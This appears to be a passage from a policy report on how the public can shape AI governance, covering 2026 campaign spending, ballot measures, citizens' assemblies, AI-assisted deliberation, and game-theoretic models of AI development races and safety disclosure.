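Win rates are no better as evidence, since a group can raise its own by backing candidates who are certain to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) documents this most fully for Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. The AI groups also moved towards safe seats. Sledge found that, by late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Sledge's interviewees attributed this to the industry's unpopularity. A simpler explanation, which may also be true, is that a donation to someone certain to be in Congress buys goodwill at no risk.

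The money could influence policy even if it never changed an election result. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), Molly White said that one junior member would have little effect on AI law, and that a major purpose of the spending was to send a message to other candidates. If a legislator drops an audit requirement for fear of an $8 million campaign, election results won't show it. But the threat does not seem to have silenced many people this year. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) found candidates still pressing for AI safety rules after the June primaries. Leading the Future ended the cycle with just over $20 million, and its donors could easily replace what it spent.

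### Direct votes in 2026

A ballot measure avoids the problem of bundled issues by putting one question to voters. The United States has no national referendum, so Americans cannot vote directly on the Sanders bill, but about half the states let citizens propose laws by collecting signatures.

US voters gave their clearest verdict of 2026 on data centres, which lost 40 of 41 ballot votes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Voters in ten states backed restrictions, and *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports concern about electricity costs and local control. The results don't show whether residents would have accepted a data centre in return for cheaper power or a yearly payment, because they could only vote for or against a restriction.

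California came closest to a vote on AI wealth. Its voters rejected Proposition 40, a one-time tax of 5% on most of a billionaire's wealth, including ownership of companies (Kaplow 2026, *California voters defeat billionaire tax proposal that divided Democrats*). The tax would have applied to billionaire founders of AI companies who live in the state. A health workers' union, SEIU-UHW, sponsored the measure, mainly to pay for health care. Opponents said it would drive the wealthy out of California. They spent $378 million, more than ten times as much as supporters (Hwang 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked*). The opponents' spending was nearly five times what AI super PACs spent on all their congressional races.

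California voters rejected Proposition 40, the proposed billionaire tax. They also passed a measure that makes such a tax much harder to enact, as ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026) reports. But they did not oppose all taxes on the rich. On the same ballot they approved a tax on high incomes, one of five tax questions that LAist's *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures* (2026) describes. Treating income and wealth differently is sensible, since income is easier to measure and a founder can pay income tax without selling shares.

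Some of the 69% support for public ownership in Verasight's poll would probably disappear in a real campaign, but this defeat is weak evidence of how much. The poll was national and concerned companies, and the warning that rich people would move away is much weaker against a federal tax, which American citizens owe wherever they live. Nobody knows how the vote would have gone if the two sides had spent equal amounts. The union plans to try again in 2028.

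A California measure that dealt with AI directly never reached the November ballot. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, proposed rules in 2025 for chatbots that children use, and OpenAI filed a rival measure. In January 2026 they merged the two proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which included independent safety audits with reports to the attorney general. The sponsors later took the act to the legislature instead.

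California lets sponsors withdraw a measure before it qualifies, and some use this to bargain with legislators. In 2018 the property developer Alastair Mactaggart withdrew a privacy initiative on the day legislators passed a law giving Californians the right to learn what data companies hold about them. The threat of a vote produced a disclosure law that the technology industry had resisted. It also gave unusual influence to someone who could pay to collect hundreds of thousands of signatures, which OpenAI can afford more easily than almost any of its critics.

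### The Swiss vote on a basic income

On 5 June 2016, Swiss voters voted on a constitutional amendment that would guarantee everyone an unconditional income high enough to live in dignity and take part in public life. Campaigners had collected more than 100,000 signatures for it. The amendment left the amount and the funding to a later law, but campaigners suggested 2,500 francs a month (about $2,500 at the time) for each adult and 625 francs for each child.

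Supporters of a basic income argued that machines would take over much paid work, and some demonstrated in robot costumes. They also said that the income would reward unpaid work, such as caring for relatives, and free people to study or start a business. Opponents, including the government, answered that it would weaken the incentive to work, especially for people on low wages, and might attract immigrants.

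The two sides also disagreed about the cost. The government put it at 208 billion francs a year, nearly a third of the country's economic output. Most of that would have replaced existing income. Someone who earned 6,000 francs a month would have received 2,500 as basic income and kept 3,500 as wages, and the government expected to recover 128 billion francs this way. Another 55 billion would have come from benefits the basic income replaced. The remaining 25 billion would have required spending cuts or new taxes, and the amendment did not specify which.

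The proposal lost in every canton, with 77% of voters against it, and the result settled the matter for years. But a voter who wanted 1,000 francs a month, or who would have accepted 2,500 with a credible plan to pay for it, had to vote the same way as someone who objected to the whole idea. The vote also didn't test what people would want after machines had taken the jobs. In November 2025, 78% of Swiss voters rejected a 50% tax on inheritances above 50 million francs, after another campaign about whether the rich would leave.

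### Which questions suit a ballot

Voters can answer a question of principle, such as whether the public should receive a share of AI profits, but ballot measures are poorly suited to writing the rest of the law because they can be hard to amend. California's legislature cannot amend a law passed by initiative unless the initiative allows it or voters approve the change. If SB 53 had been passed by initiative, its computing threshold could have stayed fixed until another election, even if training methods improved greatly. A disclosure measure should therefore require disclosure and let a regulator update the numbers.

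The lack of a middle option is easier to fix. The Swiss parliament can answer an initiative with a counterproposal on the same ballot. Voters may approve both and say which they prefer if both pass. Parliament offered no counterproposal in 2016, but it could have proposed a smaller basic income and a tax to fund it. California's legislature can also place measures on the ballot, but voters aren't asked which they prefer. If two conflicting measures pass, the one with more yes votes prevails, so wealthy opponents have a reason to pay for a rival measure as well as a campaign against the original.

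## What can citizens' assemblies and other deliberative forums add?

In a citizens' assembly, a small group of residents studies a question for days or months, debates it and writes its own recommendations. Voters in a referendum can only accept or reject a text someone else wrote, and few have time to study it. Assemblies typically have 50 to 200 members, according to Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*. The rest of the public does not choose these members and has to decide whether to trust them.

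### From the mandate to the official reply

The legislature or agency that wants advice first writes the question and sets a budget and a deadline. It should also say what it will do with the answer. Organisers then send invitations to a large random sample of addresses or phone numbers. Those willing to take part fill in a short form about themselves, and a second lottery picks the members from among them.

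Organisers weight this second draw so that the members match the population on traits such as age, sex, education and region. If 40% of the public left school early but only 20% of the volunteers did, the volunteers who left early get a higher chance of selection. Political scientists call selection by lottery "sortition".

Members first learn about the subject from specialists and people with a stake in it, who give short talks and answer questions. They then talk in small groups, each with a trained facilitator who keeps the discussion on the question and encourages quiet members to speak. The groups draft proposals, read each other's drafts and revise their own. Finally, members vote on each proposal, and a good report includes the votes so readers can see where members disagreed. The authority that set the question then replies, ideally by a fixed date and with a reason for each proposal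 it rejects.

### Why refusals matter more than the margin of error

Suppose an assembly of 150 people votes 90 to 60 to pay out the public's share of AI profits in cash. If the members were a perfectly random sample, the standard error of that 60% support would be √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 150) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 8 points, so if the whole country had gone through the same process, support would probably have been between 52% and 68%. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger because members influence one another. For an assembly of 40, the margin would be about 15 points, and 60% support would not reliably indicate a national majority.

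This calculation assumes that everyone invited accepts, but very few people do. Organisers of a 2025 assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland invited 7,000 people. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 734 of them answered a survey and 177, about 2.5% of those invited, were willing to give up four days. Organisers in Taiwan sent 200,000 text messages in 2024 and received 1,760 valid responses, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity Citizens' Deliberative Assembly*.

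Small differences in people's willingness to take part can produce a large error. Suppose the country is evenly split on cash payments, but 3% of supporters accept the invitation and only 2% of opponents do. Supporters will then make up 60% of the volunteers, and probably about 60% of the assembly. A larger assembly would not fix this. With 15,000 members, the margin of error would be less than one point, but the share of supporters would still be ten points too high.

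Weighting the draw corrects this only if the traits it uses are related to people's opinions. The Swiss volunteers were more likely than other survey respondents to have a degree (49% against 44%) and less likely to place themselves firmly on the right (7% against 11%). The weighted draw reduced the share with degrees to 38%, but raised the share firmly on the right only to 8%. The organisers did not list attitudes to AI among the traits they balanced, although their survey had asked about them. Nobody knows how the survey respondents differed from the 6,266 people who never answered.

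### Assemblies that have discussed AI

| Forum | Participants | Time | Question | Who set it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, March 2024 | 447, mostly from random text messages | One day, online | How large platforms should use AI to protect the accuracy of information | National government |
| French-speaking Switzerland, November 2025 | 40, by lottery | Four days | AI in general | A university AI centre |
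| Edinburgh, March 2026 | 99 people from government, business, universities and civil society | One day | AI infrastructure, use and ethics | A university |
| California, from May 2026 | Any resident who wished to respond | Eight weeks of online input, then small groups | How AI affects work | State government |

The Swiss members chose their own priorities within AI, and their 20 proposals range from a federal AI office to more money for sports clubs. One would tax or charge providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and another would create an independent body to audit AI for ethical compliance. The members did not suggest a tax rate or explain how officials would establish that AI had caused a job loss, a problem that Casar's token tax also faces. Four days was too little time to settle such details for all of AI. The organisers describe the proposals as a basis for further reflection,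 and their report mentions no authority that had agreed to respond to them.

The Edinburgh event borrowed some methods from citizens' assemblies but was not one itself. Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Governing the Future* (2026) reports that participants at each of 13 tables wrote three policy actions on cards, which facilitators grouped to see where the tables agreed. The university then drew up 16 recommendations. Participants at several tables had independently asked for a standing citizens' assembly on AI. Participants also asked for small, local versions of benefit distribution and disclosure. They wanted companies that build data centres in Scotland to set up trusts that benefit the surrounding area, as many wind farms do, and they wanted published figures on the water, energy and carbon that AI infrastructure uses.

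Taiwan's assembly has the clearest connection to a law. Participants favoured large fines, public criteria for evaluating AI, and a role for citizens as well as experts. About three weeks later, several international technology companies told Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs they were willing to submit their language models for evaluation. An anti-fraud act took effect on 31 July 2024 (*The Ministry of Digital Affairs Strengthens Regulation of Internet Advertising Platforms*, Ministry of Digital Affairs, 2024). The largest platforms must now publish transparency reports, and the government fined Meta NT$16 million (about $530,000) for not disclosing who had sponsored advertisements on Facebook (Taipei Times, 2025).

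Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, credits the assembly with the law and says that more than 85% of the members were happy with the final policies. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs counted about 388 suspicious financial advertisements a week in June 2026, down from a peak of 77,484 in 2024. This fall suggests that the law and its enforcement worked, but it is weaker evidence that the assembly made a difference. The cabinet approved its draft of the law in May 2024, several weeks after the assembly met, which fits Tang's account. But the ministry said only that the draft matched what the public expected, and the government might have proposed similar rules anyway. The assembly may have made the law easier to pass.

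California did not choose participants by lottery for the online stage of its consultation, so people with strong feelings about AI were probably the most likely to respond. The questionnaire closed on 2 July, and the consultation moved on to small group discussions (Engaged California, *Impact of AI on work*, 2026). According to Government Technology, the state is using AI to turn the responses into policy recommendations. The state has promised that responses will help shape what it does next (California Office of Data and Innovation, *California wants to hear from you on AI*), but this commits it to very little.

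Other assemblies have dealt with digital policy more broadly. Canadian assemblies on democratic expression recommended a digital regulator and transparency about algorithmic decisions (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*). About 65 Brussels residents are advising their regional government on responsible digital technology this autumn (Hannaert, 2026, *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*).

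None of these forums had a mandate to say how a country should divide the wealth from AI or what frontier developers must disclose. The Swiss members came closest, and they brought up the tax and the audits on their own initiative.

### How a legislature treats the results

Most experience with assemblies is European and concerns the climate (Reber 2025, *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*). The French Citizens' Convention for Climate is the best guide to what happens when an assembly sends a full programme to a national parliament. President Emmanuel Macron set it up after the "yellow vest" protests, which began over fuel taxes. From October 2019 to June 2020, its 150 members worked on socially just ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030. Lawyers helped them draft their 149 proposals.

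Macron had promised to act on the proposals "without filter", by submitting them to parliament or a referendum or by turning them directly into regulations. He then immediately rejected three. One was a 4% tax on the dividends of companies that paid out more than €10 million a year, which would have helped to fund the programme. Macron argued that the tax would discourage investment, and opponents of the Sanders bill make the same objection to it.

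Ministers and legislators weakened other proposals. The members wanted to ban domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the law that parliament passed in 2021 set the limit at two and a half. They also wanted a referendum on adding environmental protection to the constitution. The two chambers of parliament could not agree on the wording, so the referendum was never held. When the members met again in early 2021, they gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how far it had taken up their proposals.

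Macron's promise was part of the problem, because a president cannot commit a parliament to pass a law. But the convention changed what parliament debated, and some of its proposals became law in a weaker form. A citizens' assembly on AI that recommended a tax on AI profits should expect similar treatment, since the companies affected would have a year or more to lobby against it.

Ireland avoided much of this trouble. In 2017 an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended allowing abortion. A parliamentary committee studied the proposal, the government put a constitutional change to a referendum, and about 66% of voters approved it in 2018. The question was narrower than the French one, and voters rather than legislators made the final decision on the constitution. Deciding a detailed tax this way would be harder, but deciding a principle, such as paying part of AI profits into a public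 wealth fund, might not be.

### Consultations run by AI companies

Developers have asked the public for advice too, mostly about how their models should behave. In 2023 OpenAI chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and gave each $100,000 to test ways of collecting public input on AI. Hélène Landemore, a Yale political theorist who advised the programme, complains in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that it never grew to anything like the scale OpenAI could support.

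In the same year Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a list of principles that the model uses to criticise and revise its own answers. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles and voted on one another's suggestions. The researchers turned the popular ones into a constitution and trained a model on it. In some areas, this model gave less biased answers than one trained on Anthropic's own constitution.

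Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on respect for people with disabilities, to the constitution for its 2024 models. But in January 2026 it published a new constitution. According to Landemore, a small internal team wrote it with help from the model and a few outside experts. Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 of its users in one week in 2025. Interviews on that scale can show what users hope for, but the users did not deliberate with one another, and people who avoid Anthropic's products were not interviewed.

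Meta's community forums were closer to a real assembly. In 2022 nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries met in small online groups to discuss bullying in virtual reality. Two later forums, each with more than 1,000 people, discussed chatbots, including what a chatbot should tell users about itself and how long companies should keep data.

All three companies were free to ignore what they heard. They also chose the questions, none of which covered who should own the company or what it must tell regulators. In a separate survey of 1,000 Americans for OpenAI and the Collective Intelligence Project, people had views on OpenAI's accountability. Tang summarised the early results as a demand for good governance and for OpenAI to answer to its users.

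A donor can give up this control. In 2024 the Austrian heiress Marlene Engelhorn let 50 residents of Austria, chosen by lot, decide how to give away €25 million of her inheritance. They met over six weekends and divided it among 77 organisations. Anthropic and OpenAI have not yet settled who will choose the beneficiaries of their donated equity, so they could do the same. Each company would have to legally bind itself to the members' decision before they met, or it could change its mind on seeing the results.

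Landemore wants the companies to go much further and use their chatbots to survey people worldwide on what AI should and should not do. OpenAI, Google and Meta each reach around a billion people a month. Online discussions between people would follow, then national assemblies and a global one. She acknowledges that AI models' values are often more extreme than the average person's, which could distort the results. The companies also have a direct interest in the answers, so a chatbot would have to be unusually well designed for anyone to trust its summary of views on, for example, whether the public should own half of its developer. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), an essay written with Tang, instead calls for an assembly independent of both developers and governments.

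### AI as mediator and as stand-in

AI could make deliberation much cheaper by doing work that now requires trained staff. The best-known early test was of the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers described in the journal *Science* in 2024. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that the better argument, rather than power or status, should decide public questions.

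Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a question, and the system's language model drafted several statements that the whole group might accept. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts and selected the most promising. Members criticised that draft, the system revised it, and the members voted. The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views often moved closer together.

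That lead is modest, and the human mediators were other participants, not professionals. The members also never spoke to each other. The experiment therefore showed that a 2024 model could write a good compromise, which is only part of a facilitator's job. Today's models would presumably write better ones.

In November 2026, Anthis, Burke and colleagues tested AI agents that argue on a person's behalf (*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*). The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, recruited 746 Americans with quotas for age, sex, race and politics. Each person tried, in random order, three ways of dividing an AI safety budget among four priorities.

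| Process | What the person did | Average satisfaction, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Debated four AI agents that played other members of the public | 7.6 |
| Agent as representative | Gave an interview to an agent, which then debated the other agents | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Gave an interview to one AI, which wrote the budget alone | 6.1 |

The researchers report that the representatives closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion. That figure matches the results of one questionnaire, but in the table's direct comparison, the representatives closed only a little over half of the gap. On fairness, they closed 82% of the gap, and the remaining difference from direct discussion was too small to distinguish from chance.

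These results provide little evidence about how agents compare with a citizens' assembly, because no participant debated another person. When asked to imagine such a debate, participants split evenly on whether they would prefer it to an agent. The study also measured how people felt about the process, not the quality of the budgets.

The same researchers ran 5,947 discussions among agents representing simulated people, to see what gave an agent influence. The final budget was closer to a person's wishes if their agent wrote longer messages, cooperated less or spoke later. Of the five models tested, Claude Opus 5 gained the most influence and Mistral Large the least. If citizens brought their own agents, those with a better model or more aggressive instructions would in effect have extra votes. An organiser could reduce these advantages by giving everyone the same model, limiting the length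 of messages and varying the speaking order.

AI agents may also agree too easily. In 1,000 earlier discussions about rules for groups of AI agents, every group reached agreement at the first opportunity, so the researchers switched to a fixed budget in which one priority could gain only if another lost. People deciding who gets the money from AI would face such trade-offs from the start.

Agents could read secret test results that ordinary members may not see, which would help with decisions on disclosure. But the people they represent could not check whether the agents had judged the evidence as they themselves would have, so they would have to trust the agent instead of the company. Enríquez and colleagues would limit AI to helping people find information, express their views and understand each other, because much of the value of deliberation comes from people changing their own minds.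 In the budget study, people's own preferences moved by 15.4 percentage points on average after they took part directly and 13.9 after an agent took part for them, so using an agent lost little on that measure.

Even a tool that only summarises comments can change the outcome. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) gives the example of 10,000 comments on a transport plan, of which 200 concern its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. An automatic summary might put those 200 in a general category or drop them, and neither the organisers nor the participants could easily tell. Weinberg recommends showing people how the tool classified their comments and letting them object.

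### Nobody can vote the members out

Voters can remove a legislator who supported a public wealth fund that collapsed, but they can do nothing to the members of an assembly that has disbanded. Fung and Gray's argument from consent also implies that assembly members have no right to compel a company to do anything, because nobody elected them.

The usual reply is that an assembly only gives advice. Its members also have no campaigns to pay for, so super PACs would have no leverage over them. But an assembly that can only advise is easy to ignore, as members of the French citizens' assembly found, and giving it the power to decide would raise the original objection again.

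A legislature can avoid this choice by keeping the decision but committing in advance to a public vote on the main recommendations. Elected members could still reject them, but voters would know which members had done so. A working group report published by the Scottish Government recommended connecting assemblies to the committees of the Scottish Parliament, which could then examine the recommendations and the process that produced them.

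A referendum also keeps the final decision with the people who bear the consequences, but voters who have not heard the evidence may disagree with an assembly that has. In British Columbia, Canada, an assembly voted 146 to 7 in 2004 for a new electoral system. About 58% of voters supported it in a referendum the next year, just short of the 60% required. In a second referendum in 2009, about 61% chose to keep the old system.

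### Whoever writes the question can shape the answer

An assembly on how to spend the shares that AI companies donate might run perfectly and still never consider whether the companies should give more. Organisers choose the speakers and the reading material as well as the question. Their influence is a bigger problem when they have a stake in the subject, even if they act in good faith.

The Swiss assembly's host, the AI Center at the technical university EPFL, provided the main introductory speaker, and the members later recommended lasting public funding for AI research, citing EPFL as one example. They also left with a more favourable view of AI. The Edinburgh report recommends a standing citizens' assembly with the University of Edinburgh as its institutional partner, and long-term funding for the national supercomputer that the university hosts. These may all be good ideas, but an organiser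 that could benefit from the recommendations should not be the only one choosing the evidence.

The Swiss members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 on an 11-point scale, which is good evidence that they did not feel pushed. It is weaker evidence of balance, since people cannot easily notice an argument that nobody presented. Having opponents and supporters jointly approve the speakers and materials would protect balance better. Members should also be able to call their own witnesses and to change the question if they find it too narrow. For an assembly on AI wealth, the organisers could give Sanders's staff, OpenAI and a critic of both an equal right to add evidence.

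Online platforms make framing harder to see. When thousands of people submit ideas, nobody can read them all, so an algorithm chooses which ones each person sees. Grossi (2026) observes in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* that very little research has examined which algorithms such platforms should use. Until researchers know more, organisers should at least publish the rule their platform uses to choose ideas.

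### Some people talk more than others

Some members of a citizens' assembly will be more persuasive than others, even if a lottery gave people an equal chance of a seat. Enríquez and colleagues note that in ordinary public meetings, people with time, confidence and skill at speaking have the advantage over shift workers, parents and people who are less fluent in the language. Expertise adds to the problem in a discussion of AI, because members may also trust a software engineer's views on taxes.

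Facilitators, payment for members' time and help with childcare can reduce these differences. Taiwan's online platform managed speaking time and encouraged people who had said little. The Swiss organisers began the second day with an exercise on inequality between members. Members later rated respect within the group at 10.1 on the 11-point scale. Such ratings can miss people who felt unable to speak and blamed themselves. Recording how long each person talks and how often their ideas reach the final text would be a better test.

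This problem is worse in legislatures, because party leaders and committee chairs control what comes to a vote. The objection is a good reason to run assemblies carefully, but a weak one for leaving the decision to Congress alone.

### Which parts of the two decisions suit an assembly?

In *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) argues that assemblies are well suited to judging what a society values and how much risk it will accept. They can also set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency and review afterwards whether the officials acted properly. They are badly suited to working out what went wrong in a technical incident, because that requires speed, special training and sometimes secret information.

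An assembly could decide how to use the public's share of the gains from AI. Members could divide a realistic sum, such as the $350 billion a year that Sanders's office expects, among cash payments, services, help for displaced workers and savings for later generations. They could also say whether any of it should go to people abroad. A fixed total would force them to consider trade-offs that most polls leave out.

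Members could also compare public shares in AI companies, a tax on profits and no change, after hearing how each would work. If no option beat both of the others, they should publish the result of the vote between each pair. Specialists should handle work such as valuing Google's AI business or drafting a tax that survives a constitutional challenge. For example, the members might decide that payments should rise as people lose work, and economists could then choose which measure of job losses would trigger the increase.

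Since 89% of Americans already say they want companies to publish safety test results, an assembly that merely agreed would add little. It could add more by recommending what to do when disclosure conflicts with other interests. Members might decide how long a company may keep a weakness secret after fixing it, or whether protecting trade secrets justifies withholding figures on job losses. They could also recommend who should choose a developer's auditor, and settle when and for how long officials may suspend a model before an emergency makes calm discussion difficult.

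Secret evidence is a difficulty, but there is a precedent for showing it to randomly selected citizens. Federal grand jurors in the United States hear confidential evidence and face penalties for revealing it. A small panel could work under similar rules to review old incidents and judge whether the regulator was right to keep them from the public. An assembly without access to secrets could still study cases in which the company has since fixed the problem and published the details.

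An assembly could also help voters judge a ballot measure. Oregon has asked panels of about 20 voters several times to study a measure for a few days and write a one-page statement for the official voters' pamphlet. A statement like that could have been useful in California's vote on the billionaire tax, where opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one.

The same assembly members could consider both decisions, which no committee of Congress does. It would make sense for them to start with disclosure, so that they know which figures on profits and jobs are missing before they discuss how to share the gains. The legislature that commissioned the assembly could then use its subpoena power to get those figures.

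## How does competition limit what a legislature can decide?

Competitive pressure is the disadvantage, real or feared, of accepting a rule or tax that rival companies or countries do not accept. It can make a legislature hesitate even when it knows what it wants from AI companies. This pressure has two sources. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others compete for customers and to build the best model, and one US law can bind all of them because they all sell in the United States. The American and Chinese governments compete for economic and military strength, and no legislature can bind both. Politicians often cite competition with China to argue against rules that mainly affect competition between American companies.

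### Why a company might not disclose alone

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to publish their safety test results. Publishing costs a developer $40 million, because its rival learns from the results and some customers are scared off. It also increases public trust in AI in general, which is worth $30 million to each developer.

| | B publishes | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A publishes | Both gain $20 million | A loses $10 million, B gains $30 million |
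| A stays silent | A gains $30 million, B loses $10 million | Neither gains or loses |

A is $10 million better off staying silent whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both stay silent, although each would gain $20 million if both published. A law requiring both to publish would give each company that gain, so a company could sensibly lobby for the law while refusing to publish first. The penalty has to exceed the $10 million a company saves by disobeying. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be too low in this example, unless a company that was caught also lost customers.

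Now suppose the law binds only A, because B operates abroad. A loses $10 million, B gains $30 million, and A's managers ask for repeal. The legislature might still keep the law, because the table covers only the two companies. If the published results prevented $100 million of harm to the public, it would be reasonable to accept A's loss.

B can avoid the law only by not selling in A's country, so it will publish too if selling there is worth more than $10 million to it. The EU's rules work this way, since they apply to any company that offers a model there. But a rival can sell in a market and still fall below the law's thresholds. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI had by May 2026 identified only three models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, all American, and about fifteen trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. An early version of New York's RAISE Act also covered cheaper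 models trained on the outputs of larger ones, probably because of the Chinese company DeepSeek, but legislators dropped that clause.

### Which companies asked for disclosure laws

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. It argued that without the law, developers could face growing pressure to cut back their own safety and disclosure programmes to compete, as the example predicts. The industry does not have a single position on regulation. OpenAI asked California for more regulation after its security incidents, but its president helped to fund a super PAC that wants light regulation, and Meta refused to sign the EU's code.

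Companies also have a self-interested reason to support these laws. A company that already publishes a safety framework gives up little when the law requires one, while its less open rivals have to disclose more. CSIS found that state bills passed when they matched what developers already did and failed when they required much more. The industry opposed outside evaluations, which would have changed what developers did.

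Some critics suspect that large companies want regulation to keep small ones out. That worry is fair for licensing but weak for SB 53, because the law's heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

### Racing to the precipice

The best-known model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), is about safety precautions rather than disclosure. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

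A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. Here e stands for enmity. Losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster when e = 1, while the team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0.

Suppose there are two teams, with µ = 2 and e = 1, and neither knows any team's capability, even its own. Both start with full safety. If one cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by half a point. But the cut also adds one point of disaster risk in the half of cases that the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss cancel, so neither team cuts safety and the risk of disaster is zero.

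If both teams know both capabilities, the stronger team wins, but only by keeping its safety level no higher than its lead. If it leads by 0.3 and sets safety at 0.3, its score equals that of a rival that takes no precautions. With any more safety, the rival could beat it by dropping nearly all precautions. So the leader stops at 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk is 42%. When each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 33%, because teams with low capability cut safety to improve their chances, and one of them sometimes turns out to be the stronger team.

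The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster at µ = 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

With two teams, halving the enmity between them nearly halves the risk. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds a windfall clause to the same model. If the losing company or country could expect a share of the winner's gains, it would have less reason to take risks to avoid losing. A dividend paid only to Americans would not reduce that incentive for a rival in China.

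Adding teams usually raises the risk. A team with four rivals would rarely have won anyway, so cutting corners seldom endangers a victory of its own. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that above a certain number of companies, all of them race even though they expect reaching the goal to leave them worse off. But competition can also make companies wait. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that a company may delay its product to learn from its rivals' experience, and public incident reports would give it more to learn from.

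### Does knowing more about rivals really raise the danger?

The finding about information depends heavily on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model, so that a team with a lower score sometimes wins. Publishing everyone's capabilities then makes rivals compete less if they turn out to be far apart, but cut safety sharply if they turn out to be close. Overall, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge in this model, except when a small lead makes victory almost certain.

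Developers know how good their own models are with or without a disclosure law, so the relevant comparison is between the last two columns of the table. For two teams at e = 1, the difference is nine percentage points, and a moderate amount of luck could reverse it. The original result is therefore a reason to be careful with some kinds of information, but a poor argument against disclosure in general.

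Limited evidence on how people behave in such races comes from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026). Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps but could cause a setback. Participants chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had done so, and those who had fallen behind tended to choose it more than those ahead. These findings came from exploratory analysis after both of the researchers' planned hypotheses had failed, and a short game is very different from decision-making in a company. Still, if people copy a rival's caution as well as its recklessness, publishing good safety practices could encourage rivals to be careful too.

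### Which disclosures could speed up a race

In these models of competition, the danger comes from developers learning how far a rival has got. They can learn little about that from a rival's profits, its owners or the jobs its customers have automated. A safety framework describes precautions, and a model report is published when the model is released and rivals can test it themselves. The sensitive facts concern unreleased AI models, and California already keeps developers' reports on those confidential.

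Warnings about dangerous abilities are the hardest case. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious weaknesses in widely used software. The company restricted access to the model and helped defenders make repairs, but the announcement also showed rivals what was possible. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) notes that public records cannot establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans. A clearer example comes from mathematics, where OpenAI reported that it began trying to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

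In Ding's model, the developers with the most valuable leads have the most to lose if a rival speeds up, so they withhold warnings more often. A government could reward companies for issuing warnings. But within a certain range, doubling a company's total benefit from warning doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one makes the rival speed up, so the rival speeds up four times as often. Adding a confidential channel makes each public warning less likely to have this effect. Voluntary warnings still reduce the overall risk of an accident when preventing one is the company's only reason to issue them.

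Secrecy can make a race harder to stop, which is a reason for companies not to hide their internal models from everyone. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that can speed up or pause at any time and respond to each other. Mutual restraint is harder to sustain when a company can hide its progress until it releases a product, because it can build a large lead before its rival reacts. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), they find that if each company is very slow to learn that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes.

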